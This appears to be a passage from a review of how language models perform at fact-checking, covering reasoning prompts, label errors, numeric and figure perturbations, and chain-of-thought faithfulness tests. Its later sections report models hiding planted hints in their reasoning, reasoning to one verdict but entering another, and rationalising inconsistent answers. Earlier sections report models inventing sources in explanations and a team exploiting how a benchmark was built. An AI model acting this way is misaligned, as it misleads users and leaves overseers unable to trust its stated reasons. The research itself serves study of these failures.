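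| Source of claims | Ng and colleagues (4 models) | Wadhwa and colleagues (5 models) |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (several steps) | +3.0 | +6.8 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| MedQA (medical knowledge) | +0.5 | +1.7 |

In both studies, the gain was largest on the claims that need several steps of inference. Individual results varied much more than the averages did. Llama 3.1 8B gained ten points on the medical claims in one study and one point in the other. The two teams used different prompts and settings, and Ng and colleagues ran a compressed version of the model.

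Later work has found larger average gains on other tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) tested two small models on 25 tasks. Chain of thought raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 46% to 69% and that of Qwen 2.5 7B from 52% to 77%, although it lowered accuracy on some tasks.

Adjusting the models' internal state just before they gave a direct answer raised accuracy to 85% and 86% with about a tenth as much text, so the models could often have reached the correct answer without a long chain of thought. But nobody could use this method to check a new claim, because the adjustment requires knowing which internal states lead to the correct answer.

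Chain-of-thought prompting appears to help GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2024, identify false social media posts. *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation* (Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues, 2026, *JMIR Infodemiology*) reports an accuracy of 65.6% with a zero-shot prompt, 68.9% with examples and 72.1% with chain of thought, although the abstract gives 67.2% for chain of thought.

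The published scores imply that the test set had only 61 posts, of which 44 were misinformation. Labeling every post misinformation would also score 72.1%. The gain over the zero-shot prompt is four posts. Wojtczak and colleagues call this gain statistically significant, but if their significance test covered only these posts, an exact version of it could not give a p-value below 0.125, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

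The number of labels doesn't seem to determine whether reasoning helps. In Zhang and Gao's tests, reasoning lowered scores with both three labels and six, while the Japanese procedure raised them with six. Results with two labels are mixed. None of these studies changed only the number of labels, so its effect is uncertain.

It may matter more whether the reasoning addresses the differences between labels. The Japanese procedure has the model decide how the passage relates to the claim and includes worked examples of this step. The F1 score for "partly supported" rose from 0.19 with plain examples to 0.30. A model told only to think step by step might find that part of a claim is wrong but still have no basis for choosing between "half true" and "mostly false".

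### Training a small model to reason

Chain-of-thought prompting works only in models that are large enough, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, though the necessary size is falling as training improves. Factors other than size also matter. In tests by Wadhwa and colleagues, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters gained six to eight points from chain of thought on all three datasets, while the larger Mistral 7B lost accuracy on all three.

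Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, compared prompting a very small model to reason with training it to do so. They used Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion parameters, and asked whether a document supported a claim. GPT-4o mini had written reasoning for the training examples, and the researchers kept about 24,000 for which its label matched the official one. They then tested four versions of the small model on 29,300 other examples:

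| Version of Gemma 3 1B | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 55.7% |
| Untrained, zero-shot chain of thought | 51.4% |
| Trained on verdicts only | 57.5% |
| Trained on reasoning and verdicts | 78.1% |

Guessing would score 50%, so asking the untrained model to reason removed most of its small advantage over chance. Rao and colleagues tried only one chain-of-thought prompt, and another might have lowered accuracy less. After training on written reasoning, the same model slightly outperformed MiniCheck (77.4%), a specialized fact-checking model seven times its size.

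The 20.6-point gap between the two trained versions probably overstates the value of the reasoning, because the version trained only on verdicts did surprisingly badly. AlignScore, a classifier about a third of its size that writes no reasoning, scored 70.4% on the same test. On scientific claims, the verdict-only version scored 21.7%, far below chance. A model that had learned too little would score near 50%, so something else may have gone wrong, such as answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read.

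The trained model also did poorly on claims that required school-level arithmetic, labeling 52.2% of them correctly, barely better than guessing. Adding about 400 arithmetic examples and 600 scientific ones to the training data raised this to 61.0%.

Rao and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for correct labels and the right format. This lowered the score of the untrained model to 52.6% and that of a model already trained on reasoning to 74.2%. The rewarded models often accepted a claim just because it used the same words as the document.

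The model was most accurate when its reasoning was of medium length. It accepted too many claims when its reasoning was very short and rejected too many when it was very long. This doesn't show that length causes the errors, since harder claims may lead the model to write more.

### Models that reason by default

Telling a reasoning model to think step by step adds little, because the model already does so. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) measured the effect on questions about clinical trials and patients. With the instruction, accuracy fell by half a point for OpenAI's o3, stayed the same for Gemini 2.5 and rose by five points for DeepSeek-R1. The test had only 40 questions, so five points is about two questions. In other research, described in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), the instruction significantly lowered reasoning models' performance on tasks from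 cognitive psychology.

Many reasoning models also have a setting for how much they reason, but raising it doesn't reliably improve fact-checking. *The Future of Facts* (2026) tested how well models recall facts and how well they judge whether a stated fact is correct. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium made it more biased towards accepting statements as correct, and the medium-sized and small versions did worse than chance on incorrect statements. The effect was small in the larger Gemini 3 models, while the smallest became less biased only because it accepted fewer correct statements. Recall hardly changed in any of the models, which fits the modest and uneven gains that DeVerna and colleagues found for reasoning models that weren't given evidence.

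Reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model check its evidence more carefully. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave three Claude models and a Qwen model sources that described how they had reached their conclusions. Sources with bogus numbers influenced the models about as much as sound ones did, whether reasoning was on or off. Fact-checkers may therefore have to ask a model explicitly to check the figures in a document.

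According to *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), models that skip their reasoning can match or beat those that use it when a problem counts as solved if any of several attempts is correct. Five random guesses at a true-or-false claim would include the correct answer 97% of the time, so this result is weak evidence about how skipping reasoning affects accuracy on such claims.

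Instructions may still help a reasoning model by telling it which rules to follow. The model can't work out by reasoning whether a dataset treats unsupported claims as false or as "not enough information", or how to label a claim that is only partly wrong. A procedure like the Japanese one can specify these rules in advance. 政野 and colleagues tested theirs only on GPT-4o, which doesn't reason by default, so how much it would help a reasoning model is unknown.

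## Labels and kinds of claim on which models fail

Models make more mistakes with some labels and kinds of claim than with others. Missing knowledge and misreading cause many of these mistakes, but others come from claims that people also disagree about.

### Neighboring grades

If a mayor says a city's budget grew by 40% when it actually grew by 36%, PolitiFact's definitions would allow either "mostly true" or "half true". An editor has to decide how serious the four-point error is, so more evidence about the budget wouldn't settle which label to use.

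Choosing among several labels is harder for models than choosing between true and false. With web evidence, the best Llama model that Sahitaj and colleagues tested was right on 40.5% of claims with five labels and 73.4% with two. Some of that gap is due to chance, since guessing each label as often as it occurs would be right 21% of the time with five labels and 50% with two. Even allowing for this, the model did better with fewer labels. Its accuracy was 24% of the way from the guessing rate to a perfect score with five labels, 35% with three and 47% with two. The search results added only five percentage points to its five-label accuracy.

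Partly false or misleading claims remain difficult when models are asked only for "true" or "false". In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) gave five models 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages and asked for "true", "false" or "no verdict". GPT-3.5's odds of being right were half as high on partly false or misleading claims as on plainly false ones. Saju and colleagues counted half-true claims as false, whereas Sahitaj and colleagues counted them as true.

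### Too much or too little "not enough information"

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, gave ten open-weight models identical evidence on claims from FEVER, its successor FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC. Annotators had labeled 215 of the claims supported or refuted. Depending on the model, 8% to 38% of these received the final label "not enough information". Usually the model chose that label itself, but in 85 of 476 cases an automatic consistency check had overridden its verdict. The error was not less common in larger models. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had the lowest count of all ten, 17 claims, against 28 for the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model.

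The models often erred on the same claims, though some of their answers are defensible. One claim called *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a horror film. The evidence described it as science fiction, and the official label was "refuted", but the 9B model answered "not enough information". A film can be both, so the evidence doesn't rule out the claim. For other claims, the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical website, and the model answered that the evidence did not address the event itself. Other errors were clearer, such as failing to divide one count by another to check a percentage.

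Eight of the ten models sometimes gave a verdict that contradicted their own reasoning. For the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions, the 9B model found the sentence saying that the holiday honors them and reasoned that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported". The automatic check detected the mismatch and changed the answer to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

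The same 9B model also made the opposite error, giving firm verdicts on claims officially labeled "not enough information". Of 65 Wikipedia claims with that label, the model got 49 right when it could search only a small collection of annotated passages, and 14 when it could search all of Wikipedia. Nearly all of the new errors were firm verdicts, though Wikipedia may contain evidence the annotators missed.

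Results from the small collection suggest that the model erred mostly because it failed to notice when related evidence was insufficient. The collection contained nothing on the subject of 39 of these claims, and the model got only one of them wrong. For the other 26, the collection contained evidence about a closely related claim, and the model got 15 wrong. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, found that models trained for the task on easily spotted cases similarly failed when the evidence was related but insufficient. A score on this label therefore means little unless the reader knows how the benchmark's creators produced its cases.

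A model may also label a claim refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it. To prevent this, the verification prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) includes a rule, with three worked examples, that evidence can never refute something it doesn't mention. The rule fits FEVER's guidelines but would cause errors on AVeriTeC, whose annotators may sometimes treat missing evidence as refutation, as with the claim "Shakira is Canadian".

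Researchers have no agreed standard for when a model should choose this label. DeVerna and colleagues counted it as right whenever their search had missed the summary of the matching PolitiFact article, even though the model might have known the answer without it.

### Conflicting evidence

Models most often miss AVeriTeC's fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". In their study of model size and multi-role systems, Pavlíček and colleagues included 45 claims with this label and gave four models the annotators' evidence. The models labelled seven, one, one and none of these claims correctly. A more elaborate system, in which some models proposed quotations for and against a claim and another audited them, labelled none correctly in any of its six versions.

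The label covers both conflicting sources and cherry-picked claims, which require different reasoning. When sources disagree, the model has to keep looking after it finds good evidence on one side. When a claim is cherry-picked, as in the example of Alice's unopposed elections, the sources may agree completely, leaving no contradiction to find. The multi-role system could return this label only if it had accepted quotations on both sides, which happened in two of its 958 verdicts.

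### Disputed and mislabeled claims

Annotators disagree about some of the same claims, with a kappa of 0.68 on FEVER and 0.62 on AVeriTeC. Neither figure measures how often two professional journalists would give a claim the same rating.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for bad labels in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks that ask whether a document supports a statement. Four language models judged every example, and at least one disagreed with the official label on about 700 (40%). Other models then screened the reasoning in those cases and kept 344 where it looked sound. Two people reviewed each of these and initially agreed on only 52%. After a second round, they concluded that the official label was wrong in 117 cases, the example was ambiguous in 159, and the model was wrong in 68.

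Wrong and ambiguous labels made up 16% of all examples and about 39% of the disputed ones. The second figure is close to the 38% that Usmanova and colleagues reported for AVeriTeC. Both are rough estimates, because models helped pick or judge the cases. An older audit, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), found an error rate of 8.1% in a sample of VitaminC, another fact-verification dataset.

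The ambiguity often came from the document. It might leave out someone's full name, or use "United" where the statement uses "Red Devils", so that a reader has to know Manchester United's nickname to match the two. Rounding caused about a tenth of the cases, such as when the document has 1,000.3 and the statement has 1,000.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples raised the macro F1 of OpenAI's o1 from 0.73 to 0.85. MiniCheck, the specialized fact-checking model, fell from second place to fifth out of nine. Some of the rise came from the method itself, since every correction changed a label to one that a strong model had already given. The method also couldn't find wrong labels that all four models had accepted. Still, a difference of a few points between two models on such a benchmark could easily come from its labels.

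### Altered numbers

*NumPert* tests whether models notice a changed number. The researchers took real claims containing numbers, together with the fact-checkers' evidence, and altered the numbers in the claims in six ways:

- writing them as words ("twelve" for 12)
- rounding them ("about 1,000 dollars")
- giving a range ("between 20 and 30 percent")
- replacing them with random ones of the same length
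- putting a minus sign in front of a percentage
- hiding them behind # signs

The first three changes can leave a true claim true, or make it false if the new number is wrong. The researchers counted a true claim as false after any of the last three. The table gives the share of correct verdicts with a zero-shot prompt. The correct answer is "true" in the first column and "false" in the others.

| Model | Original | Random number | Wrong number in words | Minus sign | Hidden number |
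|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 76% | 89% | 86% | 33% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 97% | 84% | 55% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 91% | 73% | 47% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 79% | 57% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 91% | 69% | 63% | 11% |

Accuracy fell most when numbers in the claims were replaced with # signs. The paper's abstract gives 62% as the worst drop for the leading commercial systems, but GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 74 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models often treated the # signs as a placeholder and filled in the number from the evidence. They also dismissed minus signs as typing errors. Neither reaction is unreasonable. A claim that revenue was "####### dollars" is impossible to check rather than false, and the models weren't given the option of answering "not enough information".

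Wrong numbers written as words are a better test of fact-checking, because the claim really is false. The numbers were usually about 10% too high. GPT-5 caught 86% of these errors and GPT-4o mini only 57%. Newer models have replaced these models, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

A model can also do well on false claims by rejecting too many true ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 93% of the claims that gave a wrong range, but accepted only 44% of those that gave a correct range. Showing models examples of altered claims had a similar effect. With these examples, the reasoning version of Qwen3 32B caught 45% of the hidden numbers instead of 12%, but its accuracy on unaltered true claims fell from 86% to 71%.

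### Tables and figures

*SciTrue* describes a competition that tests more recent models on scientific claims. The organizers, part of the NTCIR evaluation series, took claims from research papers and paired each with a table or figure. They made an altered copy of this evidence, for instance by changing a cell or swapping two names in a chart's legend. The claim counts as supported with the original and refuted with the copy. A model gets credit only if it labels the claim correctly with both versions, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

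These are the results for single models on the development data, with each claim judged separately:

| Model | Both labels right | Accuracy on tables | Accuracy on figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.4% | 87.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.9% | 85.5% | 83.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69.9% | 87.3% | 79.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.6% | 86.3% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 45.2% | 75.3% | 64.5% |

Even the strongest of these models, from mid-2026, was wrong on about one claim in seven. All of them did worse on figures than on tables, but the gap had nearly closed for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

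The team's much higher competition scores came mainly from knowing how the organizers had built the test. Each claim appears twice with identical wording, so a program can match the two copies and label the one with the higher score "supported" and the other "refuted". This raised the share of correct pairs from 73.0% to 93.5% for a combination of three models. Without the matching, the combination gave both copies the same label 27% of the time, which can never earn credit.

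The SciTrue team blames most of the remaining errors on alterations that leave no visible trace, such as swapped legend entries. This explanation isn't fully convincing, because the model doesn't have to detect tampering. If the swap makes the claim false of the chart as shown, a careful reader can refute it from the chart. Otherwise, the label is doubtful. Some labels were doubtful. In one pair, the only change made a result more statistically significant, so the claim still held. The organizers agreed to remove the three clearest cases that the team reported.

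### Memory against the supplied evidence

When a prompt asks for a verdict based only on a given text, the model may still use what it learned in training. The text and the training usually agree, so a correct verdict doesn't show which one the model used. Altering the text so that they disagree does show this. Suppose the text says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and the claim is that it is in Paris. The text refutes the claim, so a model that answers "supported" has relied on its training. The answer "refuted" follows the instruction, but it would mislead a user who had pasted in a hoax.

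According to *InteGround* (2025), language models that judge a claim from incomplete evidence tend to fill the gaps from their own knowledge. Suppose a claim says when and where a senator was born, but the text gives only the place. A model that remembers the date may answer "supported", although the text supports only the birthplace. Classifiers trained to judge whether one text follows from another were stricter, but on some datasets they missed many claims that the evidence did support.

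The altered tables and figures are a harder version of the Eiffel Tower test, because the changes are small. When the three models gave the original and the altered copy the same label despite the changed evidence, they may have remembered the original paper or misread the image, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

A related conflict arises when two supplied texts disagree. Adding passages from the source paper lowered the share of correct pairs from 92.2% to 84.3%, although the SciTrue team had expected them to help with claims that needed context. The passages described the original evidence and so hid the alteration. Asking the model whether the image and the passage agreed worked better. In one case, it detected that the altered table listed 80.52% where the paper had 85.52%. But this check raised the overall score by at most 0.3 points, because the passages seldom mentioned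 the detail that had been altered.

### New events, other languages and opinions

A model's training data doesn't cover events after its cutoff date. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle such events, using about 20,000 Chinese news items, roughly half of them false, and providing no evidence. GPT-4o labeled 86% of items from before its cutoff correctly, and 76% of later ones. Across all the models, accuracy fell by an average of seven points. Accuracy was also lower for news about disasters (69%) than for politics (80%) or culture (83%), even though judging disaster news takes less specialist knowledge.

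Saju and colleagues found the opposite. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 73% on claims from before its cutoff to 80% on later ones, and GPT-3.5's rose from 66% to 80%. These figures cover only claims on which the model gave a verdict. GPT-4o gave none for 43% of the full set, so its score may leave out the newer claims on which it had the least information. The older and newer claims also came from different collections. If the newer collection contained more false claims, a model that tends to answer "false" would score higher on it even without more knowledge. The drop in *CANDY* is more plausibly due to missing knowledge, though its older and newer items may also differ in other ways.

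Accuracy also varied widely between languages. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 50% of the Serbian claims and 46% of the Arabic ones, but only 17% of the German and 13% of the Dutch. Part of this difference may reflect what fact-checkers in each country choose to check. In a statistical model that controlled for several other features of the claims, the odds of a correct verdict in Arabic were still less than half those in English. Cultural knowledge can be a problem even for models built for a particular language. In *CANDY*, only 19% of the answers to 100 questions about dates in the Chinese lunar calendar were right.

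The title of *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* refers to a gap that appeared in all five models:

| Model | Claims stated as facts | Claims expressed as opinions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.0% | 57.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 43.2% | 60.9% |

"Opinion" here means a claim that GPT-3.5 labeled as opinion. It gave 60% of the claims this label, although fact-checkers had found all of them checkable. One was that Bernie Sanders's health plan would "empower Republican governors to take away Medicaid", which is a prediction about what a law would allow. Saju and colleagues suggest that models judge by tone and plausibility, which would help more with loaded political language than with a plain statistic. That would explain the gap, but they didn't test it, which could be done by rewriting the same claim in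 both styles.

### Invented facts in explanations

A wrong verdict often comes with a confident and detailed explanation. One item in *CANDY* was a false story that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. The police had found that no such case existed, but a model replied that the story was not a rumor, cited a police report, and said the local government had confirmed the number of victims.

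To see how common this is, Guo and colleagues collected 22,000 explanations from 11 models and compared them with the published fact-checks. They found 4,891 flawed ones and sorted them into seven categories:

| Flaw | Number | Share | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual fabrication | 1,703 | 35% | Invents a source or an event |
| Factual inconsistency | 1,340 | 27% | Gets a real fact wrong, such as where a World Cup will take place |
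| Overgeneralized reasoning | 716 | 15% | Accepts a specific claim because the general trend fits |
| Too little information | 451 | 9% | Says only that there is no conclusive evidence |
| Context inconsistency | 362 | 7% | Misreads the claim, often by missing a "no" or a qualifier |
| Logical inconsistency | 314 | 6% | Contradicts itself, as in "from 2009 to 2018, for a total of 8 years" |
| Instruction inconsistency | 5 | 0.1% | Does something other than fact-checking |

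Two annotators classified each explanation, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on these flaws (kappa 0.76) more than FEVER's or AVeriTeC's annotators agreed on verdicts.

When an explanation was flawed, the verdict was wrong 91% of the time. Guo and colleagues present this as the share of wrong verdicts that had flawed explanations, which is a different quantity. The 91% figure also doesn't show that flawed explanations caused the wrong verdicts, since a model may reach a verdict first and then generate an explanation to justify it.

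Fabrication was more common for news from after a model's cutoff, about which it had no facts. For such news, fabrication accounted for over 40% of the flawed explanations from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen's QwQ, so longer reasoning didn't prevent it. The researchers also took claims on which GPT-4o had failed and rephrased them as questions. It then fabricated facts in only 14% of its answers and more often said that it didn't know. Because the claims were selected for these failures, some of the improvement might have appeared if the researchers had just asked again.

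## Whether the written reasoning produced the verdict

Reasoning written before a label can influence it, but the model might have chosen the same label without it. Reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects what determined the label, so it can be correct or convincing without being faithful.

Suppose a prompt names the politician who made a claim about job growth, as the prompts in the study by DeVerna and colleagues did. The model answers "false" and cites accurate official job figures that refute the claim, so the rationale is correct. But if the model would have answered "true" for the same sentence from a different politician, the verdict depended on the name, which the rationale omits. Checking the figures would not reveal this. A faithful rationale can also be wrong. For example, a model might misread 36% as 63%, write 63% in its reasoning and pick the label that follows.

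To test whether a rationale is faithful, researchers change something in the prompt, the reasoning or the model and see what happens to the answer. Checking the verdict or the facts in the rationale doesn't show whether the rationale is faithful.

### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. They added a hint to the prompt, such as an opinion attributed to an authority. Models often switched to the answer it suggested without mentioning the hint in their reasoning.

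The test compares answers to the same question with and without the hint. If the answer switches to the hinted one, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful rationale should mention it. In fact-checking, the hint might be "A professor of economics believes this claim is false". If the label then changes from "supported" to "refuted" while the rationale discusses only the evidence, the rationale has left out the reason for the change.

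In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice exam questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young used two methods to measure how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 classified every case. In the second, a program searched for telltale phrases, and three other models classified the cases where it found none.

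| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data in the prompt lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
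| All cases | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. The phrase search counted any mention of what the professor believed, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. If a model mentions the professor's view, works through the problem and reaches the professor's answer, it is defensible either to count that as acknowledging the hint or not to. A percentage from such a test therefore means little unless readers know what counted as acknowledging a hint.

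The rate varied more between models than between the two methods. With Claude as the judge, it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure. To explain the gap, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments.

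Many users see only a reasoning model's final answer, which leaves out more than the reasoning does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the answer separately for hint-related keywords. They appeared in both in 32% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55%, and in neither in 12%. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b contained one. Young attributes the gap to training that rewards only correct answers. Length probably explains some of it, since the reasoning often ran to thousands of words and the answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short. The keywords also include common words such as "source" and "consistent", which a long text may contain for reasons unrelated to the hint.

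A hint test detects only the influence that the researcher planted. A model's written reasoning could mention the professor but omit the model's tendency to answer "false" to political claims. Results with misleading hints also may not apply to helpful ones. Young describes a study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged 95% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

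A model can be swayed by a hint and still give a faithful rationale. The wrong labels that Serafeimidi planted in prompts changed many verdicts on PolitiFact claims. If a model wrote "the prompt says this claim is false, so I will answer false", its rationale would be faithful even though it relied on a wrong label.

### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

If the verdict depends on the reasoning, damaging the reasoning should sometimes change the verdict. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this on Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake, rewording it, or replacing it with dots. The reasoning probably wasn't needed if the model gives the same answer with only dots in its place. If the answer changes after a harmless rewording, the model is reacting to something other than the content. The answers depended on the reasoning considerably more in some tasks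 than in others.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, adapted the idea to reasoning models. For each of 7,186 problems, they had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. They put this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning, as though the model had written it, and let the model continue. They count the model as faithful on a problem only if it meets three conditions:

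- Without the inserted argument, the model's reasoning and answer agree.
- With it, the text leads consistently from the inserted argument to the answer, or the model points out the flaw before changing course.
- The insertion changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its answer.

In the earlier example, a claim says that a city budget grew by 40%, but the evidence implies 36%. Normally the model works this out and answers "refuted". The inserted argument contains a calculation error that gives 40%, and it ends by concluding that the claim is supported. If the model continues from this argument and answers "supported", it is wrong but counts as faithful, whereas if it answers "refuted" without explaining why it dropped the argument, it counts as unfaithful.

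Because of the last condition, a model also fails under the paper's formula if it points out the miscalculation and returns to "refuted", since neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. But a fact-checker would want the model to respond this way.

Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful by this definition. In the task closest to fact-checking, the models judged whether a table from a scientific paper supported a claim. On this task they were faithful 58% of the time on average, ranging from 23% for gpt-oss-20b to 90% for Qwen3 32B. These rates cover only the problems where the inserted argument contradicted the model's original conclusion, which were about three-quarters of the table problems.

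Most failures came from a break in the argument, at a point that differed between models. The gpt-oss models often dropped the inserted argument immediately, without comment. This may reflect their resistance to bad arguments more than their honesty, since the argument wasn't theirs. The Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 models more often reasoned to one conclusion and then gave another. This failure is more worrying for a reader, and it also happens without tampering. The model that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, for example, reasoned that the Labor Day claim was refuted but entered "supported".

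Training seems to affect faithfulness. Han and colleagues compared versions of two small models and found that adding reinforcement learning after ordinary fine-tuning lowered faithfulness from 60% to 46% in one and from 61% to 51% in the other. That kind of training mostly rewards the right answer in the right format, so a model isn't penalized when its answer doesn't follow from its reasoning. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

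Corruption tests can give the wrong answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, checked seven tests with cases where they knew which explanation was faithful. They made one copy of a model treat Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" faithfully explains the first copy's answer but not the second's. A good test should score the faithful explanation higher, which guessing would do half the time.

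On these simple fact-checks, replacing the reasoning with dots identified the faithful explanation in 82% of pairs for Qwen 2.5 7B, but in only 28% for Gemma 2 9B. Rewording the reasoning was the most reliable test. It scored above 50% for both models on all four tasks, but the margin was statistically significant in only five of the eight model-task combinations. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that damaged text can change a model's answer just because it looks unlike anything in the training data, so the change needn't mean that the model had relied on the original reasoning.

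These scores measure how far the probability of the answer moved. When the tests recorded only whether the answer changed, they were almost useless, because both explanations usually got the same result. Faithfulness rates from different corruption tests therefore require considerable caution, especially when applied to a single verdict.

### Asking a question and its reverse

Two rationales can each look sound and still contradict each other. Suppose a model labels "Crime in the city fell last year" false because violent crime rose, then labels "Crime in the city did not fall last year" false because the total number of offences went down. A reader who saw only one rationale would have little reason to doubt it, but together they suggest that the model was biased towards answering "false" and used whichever measure of crime supported that answer.

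In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 15 models without planting hints or editing the reasoning. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and removed pairs where the same answer to both could make sense. Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" on similar questions, and it did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean.

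One pair of questions was whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the first in 198 of 200 attempts, on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. It also answered "no" to the second in 126 of 200, often on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The order of the names does not appear as a factor in either rationale.

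GPT-4o mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, 13.5%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.4%. Reasoning models had much lower rates, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But when Arcuschin and colleagues raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, its rate rose slightly. With the higher limit, it made up grounds for a "yes" or "no" on some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

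The contradictions may instead arise because the model recalls different facts when a question is worded differently, and its written reasoning faithfully reflects how it used them. Arcuschin and colleagues think this explains only part of the pattern, because the errors are consistently biased in one direction and the model's internal state partly predicts that bias before any reasoning is written. They call their evidence preliminary.

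Finding contradictions is easy and requires no access to the model's internals, so this is the most practical test for someone using a commercial service. But it misses a model that rationalises consistently. If the politician's name decides the verdict on both a claim and its negation, the two answers can be perfectly consistent. The test is also harder to apply to real claims than to comparisons of size, because it can be reasonable to reject both a half-true claim and its negation.

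### Reading the answer before the reasoning

With access to a model's internal activity, researchers can check whether the answer is already there before the model writes a word of reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small Gemma and Qwen models on questions with two possible answers. They recorded each model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They then computed

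> direction = average state before "yes" answers − average state before "no" answers

The more closely the state for a new question lines up with this direction, the more likely a "yes" answer is. The table shows how well this alignment predicted the final answer, measured by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the two answers.

| Task | Score, lowest to highest model |
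|---|---|
| Does a statement contain an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 |
| Is a social behavior acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 |
| Is a sentence about sports plausible? | 0.81–0.96 |
| Does a conclusion follow from its premises? | 0.69–0.88 |

Prediction was weakest on the logic task, where written reasoning improved accuracy most. This makes sense if the models work out the logic problems as they write but already have an answer to most of the other problems. Similarly, a model may judge "Shakira is Canadian" immediately but need written steps to judge a claim about budget growth.

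To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to or subtracted it from the model's internal state while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and more often than an equally large change in an unrelated direction. In one case, the reasoning then included the false premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the premises stayed true but the conclusion no longer followed. The reversals show that the direction influences the answer, but they don't prove that the answer was fixed at the start, because the change was applied throughout the reasoning.

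Another experiment suggests that the answer often wasn't fixed before the reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could mostly reach the same answers without it. But replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers on the anachronisms task, so a model that can answer without reasoning can still change its answer to match the reasoning it is given.

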